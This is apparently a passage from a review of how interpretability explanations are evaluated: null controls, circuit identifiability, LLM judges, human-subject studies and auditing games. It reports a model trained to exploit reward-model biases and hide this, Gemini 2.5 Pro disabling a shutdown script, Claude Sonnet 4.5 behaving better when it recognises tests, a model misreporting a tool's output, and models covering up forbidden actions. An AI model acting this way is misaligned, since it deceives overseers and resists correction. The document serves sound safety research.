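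Large dictionaries make this problem worse. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on one model and point out that with so many features, some will match a concept by chance.

Correcting for the number of tests guards against chance findings but not against misleading correlations. In GPT-2 small, a "cryptographic keys" feature correlated with the model's failures on the Mary and John task far too strongly to be explained by chance, yet removing the feature did not fix those failures.

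Researchers can also limit the search by writing down their hypotheses beforehand. Munigety (2026) did this in *From Correlation to Cause* for features that respond to particular names in the Mary and John task. Removing 15 of these features together left GPT-2 small preferring the right name in 98% of prompts. But the hypothesis about removal allowed for a large effect, a partial effect or none, so no result could have contradicted it, and writing it down in advance added little.

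### When several explanations fit

An explanation can beat every random network and still have rivals that fit equally well. A question is identifiable if the evidence it allows can single out one answer. Méloux and colleagues give an example with an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher tests a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0:

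| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, but A set to 1 | X = 0, but B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions on A and B, all three circuits fit perfectly. Preferring small circuits makes this worse, because it rules out the only complete one and doesn't distinguish between the other two. The interventions in the last two columns identify the complete circuit. In general, adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly.

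*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted how many explanations fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different algorithms can compute XOR, for example "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

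| What they looked for | Number that fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| Circuits that do the task alone | 85 |
| Ways to read those circuits as logic gates | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Ways to match one of two algorithms to the network under interchange interventions | 159 |

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number of readings, perhaps because less of the network was left unused. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

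These counts may exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, and many of the 85 circuits must overlap. But nobody knows how many circuits would fit a large model's behaviour, because nobody can list them all. Stricter tests don't guarantee a single answer either, since a flexible enough mapping can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

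Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on what people will do with it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and they lose nothing by having both. If two circuits give the same output for every input a user will try, either is good enough for predicting outputs, but not necessarily for disabling a behaviour. In the example with two copies of X, a developer who relies on the circuit with only A will remove A and find that the behaviour continues. Uniqueness matters when the surviving explanations predict different results for something the user plans to do, and in that case a researcher should report all of them.

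### Explanations as estimates

In *Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of a poll. A researcher first states three things: the questions the explanation has to answer about the network, the explanations under consideration, and how to measure a wrong answer. The score is then

average error = average, over the questions, of the distance between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

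Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case in which the questions are what the network outputs after each swap. The distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so the accuracy is 1 minus the average error. If even the best candidate has a large error, the researcher was considering the wrong kind of explanation. If several candidates have the same small error, the question is not identifiable.

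An estimate also needs a measure of uncertainty. Suppose explanation E matches the network on 90 of 100 swaps and its rival F on 86. Only the 12 swaps on which they give different answers help show which is better, and E gets 8 of those right while F gets 4. Tossing a coin 12 times gives a split at least this uneven 39% of the time, so this result is hardly a reason to prefer E.

This is the same reasoning as in choosing a foil, except that the alternatives are explanations instead of outcomes. Results that E and F both predict cannot favour either, just as facts that "Mary" and "John" share cannot explain why the model wrote one rather than the other. The choice of rival also determines how much evidence a good score provides. Beating random guessing is as easy as explaining why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "photosynthesis". A random network with trained embeddings is a harder rival,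 because it represents the claim that the score comes from the words alone. The hardest rival is usually another explanation that somebody believes.

Researchers can still choose questions or rivals that favour their own explanation, but the proposal requires them to state the choice so that readers can object. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, and they note that many checks take little compute because they reuse stored activations or need only one more run of the model.

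### Language models as judges

Language models now grade many explanations, so their judgements need controls too. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing it with people, but a high rate of agreement can mean little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' grading model, for example, agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 examples. If only 5 of the 186 had shown suspicion of a test, a judge that always answered "no" would have matched on 181 of them, which is also 97%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

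kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that always answers "no" gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Even perfect agreement with human raters shows only that the model judge can replace them. This is enough for questions that people can answer by reading, such as whether a text mentions a test, but not for faithfulness. Human raters cannot see what happened in the network, and a judge trained to match their ratings would have the same limitation.

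Vague but fluent descriptions are a particular risk. One of Heap and colleagues' random networks had a feature whose strongest activations were all on the letters "lat". Llama described it as covering nouns and adjectives "often possessing relevance to the surrounding text", which sounds careful but fits almost any passage. A judge could easily approve this description if asked whether it suits the examples, but would get little help from it in predicting which new texts activate the feature. Llama also both wrote and scored the descriptions in this study, so it may have interpreted its own phrasing better than another reader would.

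An evaluator can measure the effect of wording by giving the judge true and false explanations, each in a plain and a polished version. Suppose the average marks out of 10 are:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| True | 6 | 8 |
| False | 3 | 7 |

The judge gives true explanations 3 more marks than false ones when both are plainly worded, but only 1 more when both are polished. It also scores polished false explanations above plain true ones, so it should not be used to compare explanations from two systems that write in different styles.

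### A checklist for one result

Suppose a team searches 1,000 features for one that explains why a chatbot agrees with users' mistakes. They use 100 conversations, half of which end in agreement and half in a correction. Feature 412 sorts 70 of the conversations correctly. A language model describes the feature as "flattering the user", and a judge gives the description 9 out of 10.

1. **State the contrast.** The question is why the chatbot agreed rather than corrected the user. Every conversation contains a mistake, so a feature that only detects mistakes would fail.
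2. **Count the candidates.** Guessing gets 70 or more right about once in 25,000 attempts. With 1,000 features, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 in 25.
3. **Use new data.** On 100 new conversations, the feature gets 66 right, so it is probably not just luck.
4. **Run a null control.** The team repeats the search on 20 copies of the model with random layers and the original embeddings. In 5 of them, the best feature also gets at least 66 of the new conversations right, so p is 6/21, or 0.29. The words alone may account for the score.
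5. **Test a rival explanation.** Perhaps the feature detects confident users. The team finds 20 conversations in which a confident user was corrected and 20 in which the chatbot agreed with a hesitant one. The feature is active in 18 of the former and 3 of the latter, so the rival is right in 35 of 40 cases and "flattering the user" in 5.
6. **Intervene.** Suppressing the feature lowers the rate of agreement by 3 percentage points. Suppressing other features that are equally active lowers it by 0 to 5 points, so there is no sign that this one matters more.
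7. **Check the judge.** It also gives 8 out of 10 to "flattering the user" when the team attaches the phrase to features chosen at random. The original 9 is therefore worth very little.
8. **Report what survived.** Feature 412 tends to be active when the user sounds confident. The team has no good evidence that training created this feature or that the chatbot uses it to decide whether to agree.

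## Judging explanations by what people and auditors can do with them

Most people who ask for an explanation want to use it, for example to choose a treatment, catch an AI system's mistake or find the cause of a fault. By this practical criterion, an explanation is good if it helps someone do a task better. Testing this requires comparing how well people do with and without the explanation, while keeping the AI system and its recommendation the same. If doctors diagnose more accurately after seeing a program's diagnosis and its reasons, the diagnosis alone may account for the whole improvement.

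Studies with people often mix four outcomes:

| Outcome | How a study can measure it |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People rate the explanation, or how they felt while using it |
| Trust | People rate how far they trust the system |
| Correct reliance | Share of right suggestions that people follow and of wrong ones that they reject |
| Retained skill | How well people do the task later, without the AI |

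An explanation can improve one outcome for its users and harm another. A persuasive explanation may raise trust but also lead people to accept wrong suggestions. Someone who copies every suggestion from a good system will do well at the task but may learn nothing.

### Contrasting the AI's choice with a likely human choice

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether people learn more when an explanation addresses the mistake they would probably make. Participants read about fictional people and chose which of seven exercises would suit each one best. Natalie, for example, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys group and indoor activities.

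The AI suggests pilates for her. The one-sided explanation lists the points in favour of pilates: it suits her fitness level, builds strength and flexibility, and usually takes place indoors and in groups. In the contrastive version, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

Nobody asks the participants for a foil, so the software has to predict one:

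1. One model learns from an expert's choices how much weight to give to intensity, goals and preferences.
2. A second model learns the weights that ordinary people use, from choices they made without AI.
3. The foil is the exercise that the second model ranks highest, leaving out the AI's suggestion.
4. For each consideration, the software computes expert weight × (fit of the suggestion − fit of the foil). A positive result favours the suggestion, and a negative one favours the foil.
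5. GPT-4 turns the differences into prose.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 adults in the United States and analysed the results of 628. Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, and then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. Retained skill is the share of the last five tasks that people got right, adjusted for their score on the first five.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Accuracy with the help | Wrong suggestions followed | Retained skill |
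|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.3 | – | 0.32 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Contrast with the predicted foil | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Contrast with a random foil | – | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

People who saw the predicted foil retained more skill than people who saw one-sided explanations, by 0.4 of a task per person (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple comparisons). The two groups were almost equally accurate while they had help, so a study that stopped after the 14 tasks would have missed the benefit.

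It is less certain that the benefit came from predicting the foil well. The difference between the predicted-foil and random-foil groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise usually suits the person in some respect. A participant's own answer should be the ideal foil, but the group given explanations based on their own answers did not do significantly better than the one-sided group. However, they also saw fewer contrasts, because participants got a one-sided explanation whenever their answer matched the AI's.

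None of the explanations led people to rely on the AI correctly. On the four tasks where the AI was wrong, people with AI help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Contrastive explanations had little chance to help on these tasks, because the foil was an even worse choice than the AI's suggestion. Participants must also have rejected some correct suggestions, since copying the AI every time would have scored 71%.

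No group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the study cannot show how much of the rise in accuracy from about 0.3 to nearly 0.6 is due to explanations. Buçinca and colleagues also removed people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI help. This may widen the gap between those groups and the group without AI, though it shouldn't favour one kind of explanation over another.

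Participants' feelings were a poor guide to what they had learned. How competent they felt did not correlate with how much they learned. Their sense of connection to the AI, which included trust, correlated with accuracy (0.26) but also with following wrong suggestions (0.22). People who had to answer first and then read why the AI disagreed learned about as much as those who saw the predicted foil, but they felt less competent and less free.

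Participants took the final test straight after the other tasks, so it is weak evidence of their skill weeks later. The task also included many facts they could learn, such as which exercises help with weight loss. Buçinca and colleagues expect smaller gains in work like hiring, where there is less to learn from each case.

### Shorter explanations and trust

In the exercise study, software wrote reasons for suggestions it had been given. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs whose reasons can be read off directly. A BDI agent acts on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and its designers write down its goals and possible plans in advance.

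Suppose such an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, it had its own card, Ann was not in her office (where there is also coffee), it prefers using its own card to borrowing one, and it prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain, that it had its own card and that it prefers using it. The foil filters out reasons that apply to both options, such as the goal of getting kitchen coffee.

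Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of plans and compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive one stopped growing, so the difference in length increased with the complexity of the plans.

He then showed people six decisions, three by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, one got contrastive explanations and one got none. After exclusions, 104 people remained.

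| Outcome | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Trust in the system, out of 5 | Higher for both systems: medians of 3.5 and 3.67, against 3 to 3.17 |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in 2 of 6 scenarios |
| Feeling of understanding the system | Higher in 1 of 6 scenarios |
| Rated quality of the explanation | No significant difference |
| Preference when shown both | Contrastive in 2 scenarios, full in 2, no clear preference in 2 |

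The evidence on understanding is weak, because one significant result in six tests could easily be due to chance. The evidence on trust is more consistent, but people did not generally prefer the explanations that made them trust the systems more.

Neither kind of explanation raised trust significantly compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. They may also give people more to disagree with.

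A poorly chosen foil may explain one of the cases where people preferred the full version. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation addressed why it had not tossed the pancake instead. This left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which someone wondering "why now?" would need to know.

Winikoff describes both systems as trustworthy, so more trust was presumably appropriate. But the study did not test whether people would notice a mistake. In the exercise study, where the AI made mistakes, contrastive explanations did not change how likely people were to follow those mistakes.

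### Auditing games

Auditors looking for faults in a model may also use explanations. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and an investigator has to find it. Because the first team knows what the behaviour is, evaluators have a right answer to check explanations against, which they usually lack.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The model being audited was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained in two stages. They first trained it on made-up documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

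The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the original experiment. It could talk to the target and, depending on the run, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to find the root cause, which was that the target knows about these biases and is exploiting them, rather than just notice that the target puts chocolate in recipes.

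| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No reliable improvement |
| Data from all stages | More wins | No reliable improvement |
| Only the data with the made-up documents | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

In a typical win without training data, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, took readings across the response and found one that described a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea. NLAs mainly helped agents connect biases they had already noticed, and did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

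The last row shows how much uplift depends on what agents can do without an NLA. Agents that could search only the data with the made-up documents did better than agents that could search all the data. The agents with all the data tended to assume that the fault came from the later stages of training and looked there. Those with less data searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, so an NLA added little and, if anything, distracted them.

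Two choices by the researchers may have favoured the NLA. They read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read. They also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model. This is fair, since such evidence can establish the root cause, but it mostly benefits tools that read the model's internals.

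### Planted behaviour and natural behaviour

In the earlier experiment on ordinary conversations, no interpretability tool improved on reading the transcript, so planted behaviours may be unusually easy for these tools to detect. Karvonen and colleagues suggested that training a hidden behaviour can leave unusual concepts in the activations. The target in this game was also trained on documents that describe its behaviour in plain English, so a tool could pick up a phrase like "reward model bias". A fault that arises by accident may have no name in the training data.

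The NLA also began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the made-up documents, although its own training text did not include them. This is realistic, because auditors can copy a real model too. But starting from a copy helps most when the model has learned the cause of its behaviour as a fact it could state.

Every target in an auditing game also has something to find, which may not be true in a real audit. An investigator who always reports a hidden motive would therefore look skilled in the game. Including ordinary models would show how often a tool leads investigators to report motives that aren't there. To test whether planting a behaviour makes it easier to find, researchers could train the same behaviour into a model in several ways, including some that never describe it in words, and compare how often investigators find it.

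NLAs have also helped diagnose faults that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the readings mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five such conversations, the readings kept mentioning the language the model would switch to and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

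In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The readings suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own answer, and an attribution graph supported this.

The evidence in both cases is good because the findings were confirmed independently of the readings. An activation oracle might have answered "Russian" if asked about the user's language, but the NLA produced that answer without being asked. However, these case studies do not show how often a reading leads investigators to pursue the wrong cause.

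### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would judge its work by practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from a real goal, such as catching a model that is scheming, and choosing a "proxy task" that can be measured on current models. Success at a good proxy task should make researchers more confident that they are closer to the goal.

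Their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct activations. These scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built from a few features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model, though they were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

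The team also recommends trying simple methods first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

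Examining a model's internals did help in one case at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simpler technique.

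Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work. It now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

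The other main reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey points out that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" and what in its situation drove the decision. What drove the decision is a causal question, so investigators will often need experiments as well as readings.

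The two teams differ on when to use practical tasks. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey prefers to explore a puzzling behaviour freely and finds tasks useful mainly as a final check. Nanda's team advises most researchers to limit exploration to a set period, often about two weeks, and then to look for a task that their findings make easier. A reader objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries. Nanda's team accepts that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do.

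### False explanations that work

A more basic objection is that a false explanation can score well if it helps people with a task. In the exercise study, for example, when the simulated AI made a mistake, its suggestion came from the model of ordinary people's choices, but the contrastive explanation justified it with the expert's weights. For the one-sided explanations, GPT-4 received the suggestion without the calculation behind it and had to come up with the reasons itself. The explanations could still teach people about exercise, which was their purpose, but they did not describe how the system had chosen its suggestions.

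The same can happen in an auditing game. A tool that always gave reward-model bias as the explanation would have helped agents win the game with Haiku 3.5, but would have been useless or harmful on any other model.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of DeepMind's position, argues that a focus on tasks will crowd out understanding. Interpretability research takes a lot of resources, and under this approach it competes with methods that ignore a model's internals and need far fewer. Only work that beats those methods will survive, whether or not it explains anything. The critique cites NLAs as a tool that fails on both understanding and practical use, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the tool may invent the very thoughts that an auditor wants to monitor.

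One reply is that a task can test understanding. Nanda and colleagues count any prediction that could turn out false as such a task, and they regard auditing games as tests of whether researchers can work out what is happening inside a model. They also warn that every proxy can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss real deception. They recommend testing on different data and regularly asking how a method could succeed at the task without serving the goal. The tool that always reports reward-model bias would fail as soon as the target changed.

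Another reply is that scores not based on a practical task are no more reliable. An NLA trained from false statements, for example, reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Researchers who want to understand a network for its own sake still need a way to find out when they are wrong, and a failed prediction or repair shows this more clearly than a reconstruction score.

How much a false explanation matters also depends on how it is used. An investigator who treats a reading as a lead and then searches the training data loses some time if the reading is wrong. A monitor that raises an alarm automatically does so without this further check, so its users need to know how often it misses misbehaviour and how often it flags ordinary conversations. It can do well on both counts even if many details in its readings are false. But a company that publishes a reading as the reason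 for a model's action is making a claim about the model, and good results on other tasks do not make that claim true.
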